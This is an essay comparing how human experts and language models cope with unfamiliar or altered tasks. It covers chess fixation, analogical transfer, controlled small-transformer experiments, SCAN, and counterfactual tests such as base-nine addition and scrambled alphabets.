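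Chess players can also do worse when a change leaves the position itself intact. In *Mental Imagery and Chunks*, Gobet showed 36 players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters, positions with the pieces on the intersections between squares instead of in the middle of them. The players recalled these positions much less well than normal ones. Gobet had predicted this with a computer model that has to move each piece back to the centre of its square, one at a time, before it can recognise a chunk. If the model is right, the players' knowledge of chess was unaffected, but they needed more time than they had.

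Smaller departures from a player's experience have smaller effects. Most strong chess players specialise in a few openings, or standard ways of starting a game. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), players with similar overall ratings recalled positions and solved problems from their own openings and from others. Within their own openings, they did about as well as players one standard deviation (200 rating points) stronger.

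### Fixation on a familiar solution

Experts can also fail at a task they know how to do because a familiar method comes to mind first. Abraham Luchins showed the same effect in non-experts in 1942 by asking people to measure out amounts of water with jugs. The first five problems all had the same long solution. The next two could also be solved by a shorter method, which over 80% of participants missed. Luchins then set a problem that only the short method could solve, and 64% failed, compared with 5% of a group that had skipped the first five problems.

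Bilalić and colleagues looked for the same effect in strong chess players. They showed the players a position with two forced wins: the smothered mate, which is a famous five-move sequence that players learn early, and a less familiar checkmate in three. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win. All six grandmasters found the three-move mate, but only three of six international masters, two of eleven masters and none of eleven candidate masters did.

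The experimenters then moved one black bishop to block the smothered mate but not the shorter one. Every player who had missed the three-move mate found it. To estimate how much the familiar solution had hurt the players' performance, the experimenters also gave the altered position to weaker players. Masters whose position allowed both solutions did about as well (18%) as players three standard deviations below them whose position allowed only the short one (13%). Players that much weaker would have almost no chance against a master in an ordinary game.

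The players who missed the short mate all looked for something quicker after spotting the smothered mate, and they searched for about as long as the players who found it, typically eight or nine seconds. Strong players also underestimated the effect. Twelve of them, shown both solutions, predicted on average that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one, but only 18% and 0% did. If experts overrate their peers this much in their own field, casual impressions of how well people cope with a changed task are not a reliable human baseline.

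Better players showed less fixation, including in a second experiment with more ordinary problems. In that experiment, candidate masters found the best move 35% of the time, masters 69%, and international masters and grandmasters 92%. In a third experiment, twelve specialists in one opening correctly rejected a standard plan because of where a bishop stood. They then saw a position with the bishop on the same square, but with other changes that made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan, and none of the other seven players did.

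### Using a solution from another subject

In the chess problems, a familiar answer kept people from finding a better one. People also sometimes know an answer that would help but do not use it. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied this with the psychologist Karl Duncker's problem about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither the tumour nor the tissue. The best solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

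Before seeing this problem, some participants read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined, and a large force would set off the mines. The general divides his army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them arrive together.

| What the participants had read | Hint to use a story? | Found the converging rays |
|---|---|---|
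| No story | No | 8% (4 of 50) |
| The fortress story and two unrelated ones, from memory | No | 20% (3 of 15) |
| The fortress story alone, from memory | No | 41% (7 of 17) |
| The fortress story and two unrelated ones, from memory | Yes | 92% (11 of 12) |

The two groups that memorised three stories were in the same experiment, and differed only in that one group got a one-sentence hint that one of the stories might help, without being told which one or how. Both groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling on average 34 of its 43 elements without the hint and 32 with it. Even the 20% success rate without the hint may be too high, since two of the three people who succeeded gave incomplete solutions and said they had not thought of using the stories. Among those who had read only the fortress story, the share who succeeded rose from 41% to 76% after a hint.

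Nearly everyone could therefore remember the story and apply it, but most did not notice that it was relevant. Pedone et al. (2001) describe this as one of the most general findings of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, which included a later set with diagrams. About 10% of participants solved the problem unaided, about 30% solved it after reading a dissimilar story, and roughly another 50% solved it once they had a hint.

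People also did better when the story more closely resembled the problem. In one version, the general splits up his army to stage a parade that the whole country can see, which is the same manoeuvre but without a target to destroy. With a hint and the text in front of them, 49% of participants solved the radiation problem after reading about the parade, against 76% after reading about the attack. Those who read about the parade still did better than people given no analogy.

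These were small groups of students working on a single problem, and the researchers had presented the stories as a memory test, which may have drawn the students' attention to the wording instead of the idea. But the effect of the hint is so large that any comparison of people with language models has to control for it. If researchers prompt a model to use its worked examples but don't tell people to use theirs, the model gets help with the step where people most often fail.

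### Far transfer

Psychologists call the use of a skill on very different material "far transfer". The best-known attempts to produce it are cognitive training programmes, in which people spend weeks practising holding items in memory to try to improve their reasoning. In the studies that Thalmann and Schulz review, people improved greatly on the tasks they practised but not on others, even quite similar ones. This was disappointing, because people with better working memory also tend to do better on reasoning tests. Thalmann and Schulz suggest that transfer depends on whether two tasks use the same representations, and that using the same mental process is not enough. For example, a pianist who takes up the flute can already read the notes.

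Far transfer between puzzles with the same underlying structure does happen, but a person who can solve one may not be able to solve the other. Gick and Holyoak cite an experiment with two river-crossing puzzles in which solving the first helped with the second only if the experimenters explained which parts corresponded. Other researchers found transfer between disguised versions of another puzzle.

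Thalmann and Schulz also describe a case in which people transferred less well than rats. Both learned to sort pictures into categories, some based on a single feature and others on two features weighed together. With enough training, people and rats learned both kinds equally well. On new pictures, the rats' accuracy was about the same for both kinds, but people's dropped substantially when the category combined two features. The reviewers think that people rely too heavily on simple rules. This preference helps when there is a simple rule to find and hurts when there isn't, as one would expect from Wolpert's theorems.

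### Recovery with practice

People who lose a skill when the task changes can often get it back. In the 1970s Paul Kolers had students read text printed upside down. The first page took them roughly ten times as long as a page of ordinary print, but after about 200 pages they read at close to their ordinary speed.

Learning curves of this kind usually come close to a power law, in which each doubling of practice cuts the time by the same proportion. A curve that starts at ten times the normal duration and reaches normal at page 200 has the form

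time per page = 10 × n^(−0.43)

where n is the number of pages read and normal time is 1. Each doubling cuts the time by about a quarter. The reader is down to five times normal by the fifth page, but still takes nearly twice the normal time at the fiftieth. An experimenter who stopped after five pages would see a severe handicap, and one who tested only between pages 50 and 60 might mistake slow progress for a plateau.

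People can also recover from one fixation only to acquire another. Bilalić and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Pertti Saariluoma gave twelve chess players a problem with a familiar long solution and two shorter ones. Ten players missed both short solutions. Saariluoma then had half of the players practise one short solution and half the other. When the players saw the original problem again, each group used the solution it had practised and overlooked the other short one.

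### Where people extend what they know

Other experiments show people generalizing well beyond the examples they were given, with little or no practice. The most influential is the 1999 infant study that Marcus still cites in arguing against neural networks. Seven-month-olds listened for about two minutes to artificial three-syllable sentences that all followed one pattern, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li". They then heard sentences made of new syllables, some in the same pattern ("wo fe wo") and some in a different one ("wo fe fe"). Nearly all the infants paid attention for longer to the sentences with the different pattern. They could not have done this by remembering which syllables follow which, since none of the test syllables had occurred before.

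Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, did not accept that this required an abstract rule. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman first trained a network on many syllables to signal whether each was the same as the one before, and the network then told the two patterns apart in new syllables. Marcus objected that labelling the training syllables "same" or "different" had already supplied the rule. The modellers could answer that the infants did not start from nothing either, having heard seven months of speech full of repeated sounds. In Chollet's terms, the two sides disagreed about the infants' priors and experience, which nobody had measured. The experiment shows that people can extend a pattern to new material very early in life, but not that a network given comparable experience would be unable to. Thalmann and Schulz report that newer networks match people on some tests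 of this kind and sometimes do better.

Adults can combine skills at the first attempt after practising them only separately. In an experiment that Thalmann and Schulz describe, participants learned how rewards depended on which key they pressed. In one task the rewards rose steadily from key to key, and in another they went up and down in a regular cycle. When a later task added the two patterns together, participants chose with remarkable accuracy on the first trial.

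In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn found that people could generalise from a single example, while language models needed more, as we would expect from Sutskever's complaint about efficiency. The study used the number game, in which a player sees numbers that fit a hidden concept and judges which others fit. Someone who sees 16, for instance, might think of even numbers, powers of two or numbers near 16. People switched flexibly between rules and similarity, whereas the models relied more on mathematical rules. Their reliance on rules is nearly the reverse of the bias towards remembered cases that Thalmann and Schulz attribute to neural networks in general, so we can't assume that either description holds for every model or task.

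### Human losses on the same measures

How much of their performance people retain when a task changes varies too much for a single figure to describe. On random chess boards, players just below master kept about 0.20 of their score. The candidate masters' success at finding a mate rose from 0 out of 11 to 11 out of 11 when one bishop was moved. Critics would call a language model brittle if it did that, and the result would count towards a difference in kind on the first of the four tests set out earlier, the size of the drop after a small change. But the candidate masters plainly had the ability, because they found the mate as soon as the distraction was gone. A language model that fails on a slightly altered problem should also be retested without the distraction before anyone decides that it lacks the ability.

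People do much better on the recovery test. A one-sentence hint was enough for most of the students with the radiation problem, and 200 pages of practice were enough for Kolers's readers. The main exception is cognitive training, where even extensive practice on one task did not change performance on others. By the earlier criteria, improvement only on close copies of the practice items is also evidence for a difference in kind, but here people show that pattern.

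In several of these studies, the experimenters knew how the task was unfamiliar because they had changed it themselves. They altered the rules of bridge, scattered chess pieces, placed pieces on intersections, or inverted text. In the study of chess openings, the players' specialities showed which positions they knew well. Gick and Holyoak asked participants whether they had seen the radiation problem before, and discarded the results of those who knew the solution.

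The fixation experiments depended on guessing which solution players would find familiar, and the guess was sometimes wrong. In the second experiment, the strongest players saw the supposedly less familiar move first about half the time. The infant study is the least certain because nobody had a record of what the infants had heard at home, so the syllables were known to be new only within the experiment.

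## Small models whose training data are fully known

A psychologist who places chess pieces at random can be fairly sure that no player has studied the position. Researchers who test commercial language models can rarely be sure that a task is new to the model, because developers seldom publish the training data. Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch on data they generate themselves. They can leave out a combination of instructions, a sequence length or a use of a word, and know for certain that the model was not trained on it.

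Most of these models are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which may be words, letters or other symbols, and represents each one as a list of numbers. It then passes the lists through a series of layers, in which an operation called attention updates each token's list using information from other tokens. The models in these experiments have between tens of thousands and a few billion weights, and many were trained on only one kind of puzzle.

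### Chain of thought on strings of letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, used this method to study chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Their puzzles use two operations on short strings of letters. One, the cipher, replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. The other, the move, shifts the first letter to the end. Each problem gives a string and the labels of two operations to perform in order. For APPL, with the cipher followed by the move, the model should write NCCY as its intermediate step and CCYN as its answer.

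| Combinations of operations in training | Combination in the test | Solutions entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| The same one as in the test | Familiar | 100% |
| The other three of the four possible | New, but made of familiar operations | 0.01% |
| A single one, sharing one operation with the test | Partly familiar | 0% |
| A single one, sharing no operation with the test | Wholly new | 0% |

The most informative result is the 0.01% accuracy of models that had practised cipher–cipher, cipher–move and move–cipher, and then had to perform the move twice. They wrote the intermediate string correctly every time, but almost always gave the wrong final answer. In their training data, the cipher had always followed an initial move, and Zhao and colleagues infer that the models copied the nearest familiar pattern. The few right answers support this, because a model that wrongly applies the cipher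 second will still be right on strings such as ANAN, which both operations turn into NANA. Only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings have this property, or 0.006%, which rounds to the observed 0.01%.

Models could also reach right answers through wrong steps. The cipher and the move give the same result in either order. Models that had practised only the cipher followed by the move were tested on the move followed by the cipher, and they got every answer right but every intermediate step wrong. When the researchers replaced the cipher with reversing the string, so that the order did matter, the models got no answers right on the same test.

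Changes in length were just as damaging. Models trained on four-letter strings solved no problems with two, three, five or six letters, and one gave a four-letter answer to a five-letter problem. Models trained only on problems with two operations failed on problems that needed one or three. Stray, missing or altered symbols also lowered accuracy, and more of them lowered it further.

Fine-tuning quickly fixed some of these failures. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a few problems with the missing combination, about 0.015% of the data, the models soon solved the others. If that is a share of all four-letter strings, it is about 70 problems. Memorizing so few answers would not help with the remaining problems, so fine-tuning must have changed the procedure the models applied. Fine-tuning worked less well when the letters came in an unfamiliar order. It helped if the practice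 strings closely resembled the test strings, but did little once they differed by three edits. Zhao and colleagues consider fine-tuning a patch that slightly enlarges the training distribution.

### Whether a person would do better

Anyone with the same training might fail in two of the three cases in the table. The models that scored 0% had seen only one combination of labels, so their training didn't show what difference the labels made. And if an operation never appeared in training, no learner could know what its label meant without an explanation, which a person would normally get.

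The failures on length are open to a similar objection. If a model has seen only four-letter answers, its training data support two rules equally well, that answers always have four letters and that an answer is as long as its question. Most adults would guess the second rule, but they have used words of many lengths since childhood, which in Chollet's terms gives them better priors. Zhao and colleagues did not give the puzzles to people, and no person's experience has been limited to four-letter strings.

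The failure on the missing combination is harder to explain away, because the training data showed both operations in both positions. Most adults would probably work out how to do the move twice. Zhao and colleagues offer a theorem in support of their view, but it doesn't explain why the models failed. Like the domain-adaptation bound, it only sets an upper limit on the error. When none of the tested combinations appeared in training, that limit is at least twice the largest possible error, so it rules nothing out.

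Another objection is that tiny models trained on few tasks may not represent large ones. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models from 62,000 to 3 billion weights. They also fine-tuned two models already trained on a great deal of ordinary text. The one with 8 billion weights solved 8.5% of the problems with the missing combination, and the one with 14 billion solved 0.01%. This weakens the argument that narrow training caused the failures. But the fine-tuning lasted 24,000 steps and used only letter puzzles, which may have made the models rely on the patterns in those puzzles despite their earlier training. Zhao and colleagues accept that failures in natural language may be subtler and depend more on the task.

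By the tests set out earlier, the quick recovery favours a difference in degree, but the failure of larger models to do better favours one in kind. The larger models, however, were trained on the same few sorts of puzzle as the smaller ones. Researchers have to change how varied the training data are to find out whether larger models would still do no better after broader training.

### More varied training

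Raventós and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression problems. Each problem had its own hidden linear rule relating inputs to outputs, and the transformer had to predict the output for a new input from the examples it was given. The researchers kept the number of training sequences fixed and changed only how many different rules those sequences were based on.

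When trained on up to about 64 rules, the transformer treated every new problem as if it followed one of them. This strategy is optimal for the training problems but useless for problems that follow other rules. When trained on many more rules, the transformer could solve problems whose rules were not in its training data. For small versions of the network, the threshold was around 2,900 rules, above which they learned much as they would have from an unlimited number. The amount of training was constant, so the variety of rules must have made the difference.

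Later experiments with written-out steps have had mixed results. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) reports that small transformers could combine facts in new ways if their training data included the intermediate steps. Earlier studies without such steps had found that they struggled. The new problems still belonged to the same task as the training problems. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), models trained on structures of a single size and depth were nearly perfect on those but did badly on others, particularly when the depth changed. Writing out the steps almost always helped them generalise.

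How far such help extends varies greatly. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) trained transformers on networks of linked calculations with up to 32 nodes. With written steps, the best transformer handled about 40 nodes, but performance fell rapidly beyond that. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer learned to follow a chain through reinforcement learning. It trained only on problems of at most four steps but also solved problems of up to eleven. Following a chain means repeating one simple operation, which may be why that skill extended further. These results show that chain of thought can work beyond the training examples, but not that it usually does.

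### Shortcuts and rules in the same network

These accuracies don't directly show what a network has learned. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) designed a task in which a rule and a shortcut give the same answers in training but opposite answers in the test.

The task uses the two patterns from the infant study, ABA and ABB. The prompt contains one complete example of three tokens and the first two tokens of another, and the model must supply the third. If the example is "tuv pel tuv" and the next two tokens are "sib nar", the answer is "sib". If the example is "tuv pel pel", the answer is "nar". The rule is to check whether the example's third token repeats its first or second, then copy the token in that position from the new sequence.

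Li and Webb then introduced what they call role-token bias, which reserves some tokens for role A and others for role B. At full bias, half of the vocabulary appears only as A during training and the other half only as B. If the third token is reserved for A, the pattern must be ABA, so a model can use this shortcut to identify the pattern without comparing the third token with the others.

In the reversed test, the two halves of the vocabulary swap roles. The rule still works, but a network that relies on the shortcut mistakes every ABA example for ABB and every ABB example for ABA.

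With a vocabulary of 100 and full bias, the models were nearly perfect on new problems of the familiar kind but failed the reversed test. Models with larger vocabularies passed it at every level of bias. The likely reason is that the shortcut requires learning a separate fact about each token, while comparing positions works for all tokens at once. In five million training problems with four different tokens each, every token in a vocabulary of 100 appears in about 200,000 problems, which gives a model ample opportunity to learn 100 facts. With a vocabulary of 10,000, a model would have to learn a hundred times as many facts, and each token appears in only about 2,000 problems.

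The researchers also changed the networks' internal activity directly. They averaged the activity at the third token over many ABA examples, and separately over many ABB examples. In a new ABA problem, they subtracted the ABA average from the activity at that position and added the ABB average, leaving the tokens unchanged. If a network represents the pattern separately from the tokens, it should answer as if the example had been ABB. The flip rate is the share of problems on which the network gives that answer.

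Even without any bias, the flip rate depended on vocabulary size. When the models first reached 95% accuracy, the flip rate was 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 and nearly 100% with 500 or more. Accuracy on ordinary problems therefore did not reveal which mechanism a network used. With 100 tokens, training on ten rules instead of two raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%.

Long training had a similar effect. With 50 or 100 tokens, the models first solved the task with a statistical shortcut, and their flip rate rose sharply long after their accuracy had stopped improving. With 50 tokens, a network of 86 million weights took about 6.5 times as many steps to change its mechanism as to reach high accuracy. A network of half a million weights took longer to learn the task, but its flip rate was 96% as soon as it had learned it. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for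 the shortcut.

They then removed features of the transformer that might seem necessary for handling abstract rules, eventually including attention. This left a multilayer perceptron, the type of network Marcus had criticised in 1998, with some modern improvements. With 10,000 tokens, it had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, and high bias harmed it only when the vocabulary was small. This is good evidence that the architecture does not prevent a network from learning such a rule.

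Li and Webb's result doesn't quite match what the infants did. Every token in Li and Webb's tests had appeared in training, even if in the other role, whereas the infants were tested on syllables they hadn't heard earlier in the experiment. The networks had also been trained on up to millions of problems with the two patterns, while the infants had listened for two minutes.

### From "jump twice" to invented languages

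Researchers disagreed about the same issue long before transformers. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack systematic compositionality, the ability to understand new combinations of known parts. Someone who knows what "run", "jump" and "run twice" mean also understands "jump twice", but they thought a network would not.

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested this on recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the standard method of machine translation. They created SCAN, a language of 20,910 commands in which "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP and "jump left" means LTURN JUMP. A network learned from some of the commands and then had to translate the rest into actions.

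| Commands missing from training | Best network's accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Those that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

The random test was not trivial, since one network scored about 93% after seeing only 4% of the commands. The gap between "turn left" and "jump" shows that the networks depended on having seen an action in many different sequences. They had seen left turns this way, because a left turn is part of many other commands, such as "walk left", but they had seen the action JUMP only as the translation of "jump" on its own. Inside one network, the representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", while the representation of "jump" was not close to that of any other command.

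As combinations with "jump" were added to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones rose gradually, from 38% with eight examples to 78% with sixteen and 88% with thirty-two. Lake and Baroni pointed out that a learner with a rule for "twice" would need no such examples. A network that could translate "jump right and turn left twice" also got the shorter command "jump right and turn left" wrong.

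Other researchers disputed what the failure meant. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. According to *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019), the networks failed because they had memorised a real bias in the data, where "jump" never combined with other words. The paper's own network, which handles grammar and meaning separately, did much better. In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) tested new combinations of words that had all appeared in other combinations during training, and found considerable generalisation. But Hupkes and colleagues (2019) report in *Compositionality decomposed* that Loula and colleagues still concluded the networks had not learned to combine parts systematically.

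Lake and Baroni had written that people could undoubtedly do what the networks could not, but they had not yet tested anyone. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023), people and a small transformer took the same test in an invented language. Both were given fourteen examples showing the meanings of seven words, then ten new instructions. In one version, "wif" means a green circle, "dax" a red one and "lug" a blue one. "Wif blicket dax" means green, red, green, because "blicket" puts a circle of the second colour between two of the first. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green.

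Lake and Baroni had trained the transformer by meta-learning, or learning how to learn. The training used 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated word meanings and rules, so memorising earlier meanings did not help. In every episode the transformer saw some examples and had to interpret new instructions. For the final test, Lake and Baroni kept the weights fixed, so the transformer had to learn the new language in context.

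The 25 people gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and the transformer 82.4%. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, the figures were 72.5% for people and 77.8% for the transformer. The study examples stayed on the screen, so people's mistakes were not simply lapses of memory. One common mistake was to give one circle for each word, as if "blicket" were a colour too. This made up 24% of people's errors and 56% of the transformer's. Another was to keep the order of the words when "kiki" meant reversing it, which accounted for 23% of people's errors with that word and 14% of the transformer's.

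The close match in scores is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers trained the transformer to make human errors. They gave it the correct answer in 80% of cases and a humanlike mistake in the other 20%, proportions chosen to match the people's results. The transformer's ability to follow the rules is better evidence. When it gave its most probable answer instead of sampling one, the best run got everything right. A transformer that learned only from the 14 examples, without the 100,000 episodes, got nothing right in any of ten runs.

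Meta-learning also reduced the error rate on the old "jump" problem from 99% for an ordinary transformer to 0.2%. During training, the researchers kept swapping the words' meanings, so "jump" appeared in combinations, but with varying meanings. The objection to the image program CLIP, that its training had made the test familiar, therefore applies here too. The reply to that objection also applies, since people spend their lives meeting new verbs and using them in combinations.

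The same method still got every item wrong when SCAN required longer action sequences than in training, and when another test used more complex sentence structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that it works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the individual instructions are new, and that meta-learning alone will not enable a standard network to handle episodes that are less similar. They think that children may get better at combining words through practice, but don't claim that children learn from thousands of invented grammars.

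### When a network learns a rule

In three of these experiments, the training data were consistent with both a general rule and an association with particular items. The word "jump" always stood alone in one, the cipher always followed an initial move in another, and certain tokens always played role A in the third. Networks trained in the usual way tended to learn the association. When the researchers swapped word meanings or enlarged the vocabulary, the association became useless or harder to learn, and similar networks learned a rule that worked for any item.

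In Li and Webb's task, a network that uses the shortcut differs in kind from one that uses the rule, because knowing which tokens usually play role A doesn't help when they play role B. But with 100 tokens and no bias, a single network first used a shortcut and later learned the rule. Since the same network can learn either solution, this difference alone can't show that neural networks differ in kind from people. The complete failures on longer sequences are better evidence for the critics, because it is not yet clear what training would fix them.

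People and networks may still differ in what they assume when the data fit more than one interpretation. Lake and Baroni asked another 29 people to guess the meanings of seven invented instructions without any examples. Seventeen used one circle for each word, kept the circles in the order of the words, and gave different words different colours. Such preferences help people learn from a few examples, but they also produced many of the mistakes with "blicket" and "kiki". The experiment could not show how much these preferences are inborn and how much they come from years of using language.

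There is some direct evidence that large language models use rules that apply to variables. Li and Webb cite Yang and others (2025), who found components in such models that convert words into abstract roles, work out the pattern among the roles, and convert the result back into words. Li and Webb's small networks developed only the components that convert words into roles. If large models learn in the same way, they should do best where the words in their training data vary and only the relation between them stays the same, and worst where a particular wording almost always comes with a particular answer.

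## Familiar problems with altered rules

Nearly all the sums in a language model's training data are in base ten, so a model that has learned to add in any base and a model that has learned to add only in base ten will usually give the same answers. To tell them apart, researchers change a convention that holds almost everywhere in the training data, such as the use of base ten, but keep the reasoning that the problem needs. They call the altered problems counterfactual tasks.

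The method works on commercial models because researchers don't need to see the training data. They can be fairly confident that the altered version is much rarer in the data than the usual one, though they can't be sure it is absent.

### Addition in base nine

In base ten, 27 + 62 is 89. Adding the same numerals in base nine follows the procedure children learn at school, except that each column carries at nine instead of ten, because base nine has no digit 9. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. In the left-hand column, 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so the answer is 100.

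Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave four models 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. When asked to think step by step, OpenAI's GPT-4 got 98.2% right in base ten and 38.6% in base nine. Guessing would very rarely give the right answer, so GPT-4's retained performance is roughly the ratio of these scores, about 0.39. The other three models scored below 10% in base nine.

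A model might also fail because it ignores the instruction to use another base. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, an easier question that still depends on the altered convention. For addition, they asked which number comes next (in base nine, 30 comes after 28). GPT-4 answered 90% of these questions correctly in base nine, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of the drop.

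GPT-4 did better in bases eight (60.2%) and sixteen (74.0%), which programmers use, than in bases nine and eleven, which are closest to ten. How often a convention occurs in the training data seems to have mattered more here than how closely it resembles the usual one. With guitar chords, resemblance mattered too, and the models generally did worse the further the strings were from standard tuning.

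GPT-4 improved quickly when its input included worked examples. Its accuracy in base nine rose to 48.1% after one example, 79.7% after four and 88.4% after sixteen. In base eight, it reached 97.3% after a single example. On the recovery test, this looks like a difference in degree. Wu and colleagues see a plateau, since doubling the examples from eight to sixteen added only 2.6 points, and they doubt that more examples would close the gap. But sixteen examples is far less practice than the 200 pages that Kolers's readers needed for upside-down text.

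On four-digit additions, GPT-4 still got 83.4% right in base ten but only 14.6% in base nine. Wu and colleagues take the slower decline in base ten as a sign of memorised answers. The model is unlikely to have memorised whole sums, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. But it could have memorised the sums of single digits and combined them with a general procedure for adding columns. That procedure would still work in base nine, but 36 of the 81 single-digit sums would have different written answers. Most people who learned to add at school also know the procedure and the base-ten sums, and would have to relearn the same 36.

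### Other altered conventions

Wu and colleagues used eleven tasks in all. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on six of the others, again with step-by-step answers.

| Task | Altered convention | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out the result of a Python program | Items in a list are numbered from one, not zero | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Deciding what follows from some premises | The premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
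| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops start in each other's places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | The rule for one of the four attributes is inverted | 100% | 61.0% |
| Naming a note in a famous melody | The melody is in another key | 64.3% | 44.9% |
| Giving the coordinates of three objects | Every compass direction is reversed | 98.0% | 9.0% |

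Accuracy fell on every task when the rules changed, but by very different amounts. The raw scores can mislead because guessing scores higher on some tasks than on others. Half of the chess openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%, and GPT-4 retained only 10% of its above-chance accuracy. In the card game, it had to choose among ten cards, so guessing would score 10%, and GPT-4 retained 57% of its above-chance accuracy.

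The models stayed above chance on most of the altered tasks. Models that did better on the usual versions also tended to do better on the altered ones, which would be surprising if the usual scores came from memory alone. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can do some reasoning and some reciting.

The size of the drop can depend on the model. On the compass task, Google's PaLM-2 scored 84% with the usual directions and 91% with every direction reversed, the same change that reduced GPT-4 to 9%. GPT-4 had passed the comprehension check every time, so it could state the new directions but rarely use them correctly. Wu and colleagues suggest that the two models may have had different training data. For example, the vertical axis runs downwards in some programming libraries, which would make a swap of north and south less strange.

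Some altered tasks may simply be harder than the originals. A musician naming the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues expected that people might also do worse on the altered tasks if short of time, but not if they had enough time to reason and check. Other researchers had to test this hypothesis by giving people and models the same problems.

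### Scrambled alphabets

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people say i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Douglas Hofstadter devised these letter-string analogies, which require as little specialist knowledge as possible, to study how people notice that two situations are alike.

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu compared GPT-3 with people on four kinds of analogy, including letter strings. GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of letter-string problem. Webb, Holyoak and Lu concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training on text.

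Critics suspected that the model depended on the familiar order of the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) by moving two to twenty letters to new places, or by replacing the alphabet with a list of symbols. They showed the new order with each problem and gave the same problems to 263 people. On the simplest problems, averaged over the usual and altered alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse with the altered ones, and worst with symbols.

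People's advantage was smaller on harder problems. When the second string differed from the first in one more way, such as running backwards or having extra letters mixed in, people's average fell to 36% and GPT-4's to 27%. People also did much worse with symbols than with letters on these problems, although they coped well with an unfamiliar alphabet when the rest of the problem was easy.

Lewis and Mitchell also altered a puzzle in which the solver fills the empty cell of a three-by-three grid of numbers. If the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank, the answer is 6. The blank was always at the bottom right in the original puzzles, and they moved it to a random cell. In a test with stories, they rewrote the correct answer so that its sentences no longer resembled those of the story it had to match.

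In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) tested 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine and several models on the same five simple letter-string analogies. Each analogy appeared in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols.

| Change to the problem | People before | People after | Model before | Model after |
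|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number grid, blank moved | 72% | 77% | GPT-4: 81% | 48% |
| Number grid, symbols for digits | 72% | 70% | GPT-4: 81% | 79% |
| Story analogy, answer reworded | 78% | 70% | GPT-4: 86% | 72% |
| Letter strings, symbols for Latin letters | Adults: 88%; children: 62% | Adults: 89%; children: 67% | GPT-4o: 85% | 48% |

GPT-4o did much better than the children on problems in the Latin alphabet but much worse on those with symbols. The children had far less experience of text than the model, so this is some of the best evidence for the critics' claim about the size of the drop. But the models struggled with only some of the changes. Replacing the digits in the grids with symbols hardly affected GPT-4's score, though moving the blank lowered it by 33 points. People also lost accuracy on the reworded stories, and the difference between their loss and GPT-4's may be due to chance,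 since there were only 18 stories.

The conditions also favoured people in that they could work through as many intermediate steps as they liked before answering. Stevenson and colleagues limited each model's answer to ten tokens, and Lewis and Mitchell told the models to give only the answer to a grid. Lewis and Mitchell left step-by-step prompts for later work, arguing that the original claim was about what a model does with a simple request.

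### Whether counting was the obstacle

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to an earlier version of the criticism in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They accepted that GPT-4 did badly with a scrambled alphabet, but argued that this was because it was bad at counting. Finding the letter two places after f in an unfamiliar order requires keeping track of positions in a list, which language models were known to do poorly. On this account, the extra step would interfere with an intact ability, as with Gobet's chess pieces on the intersections.

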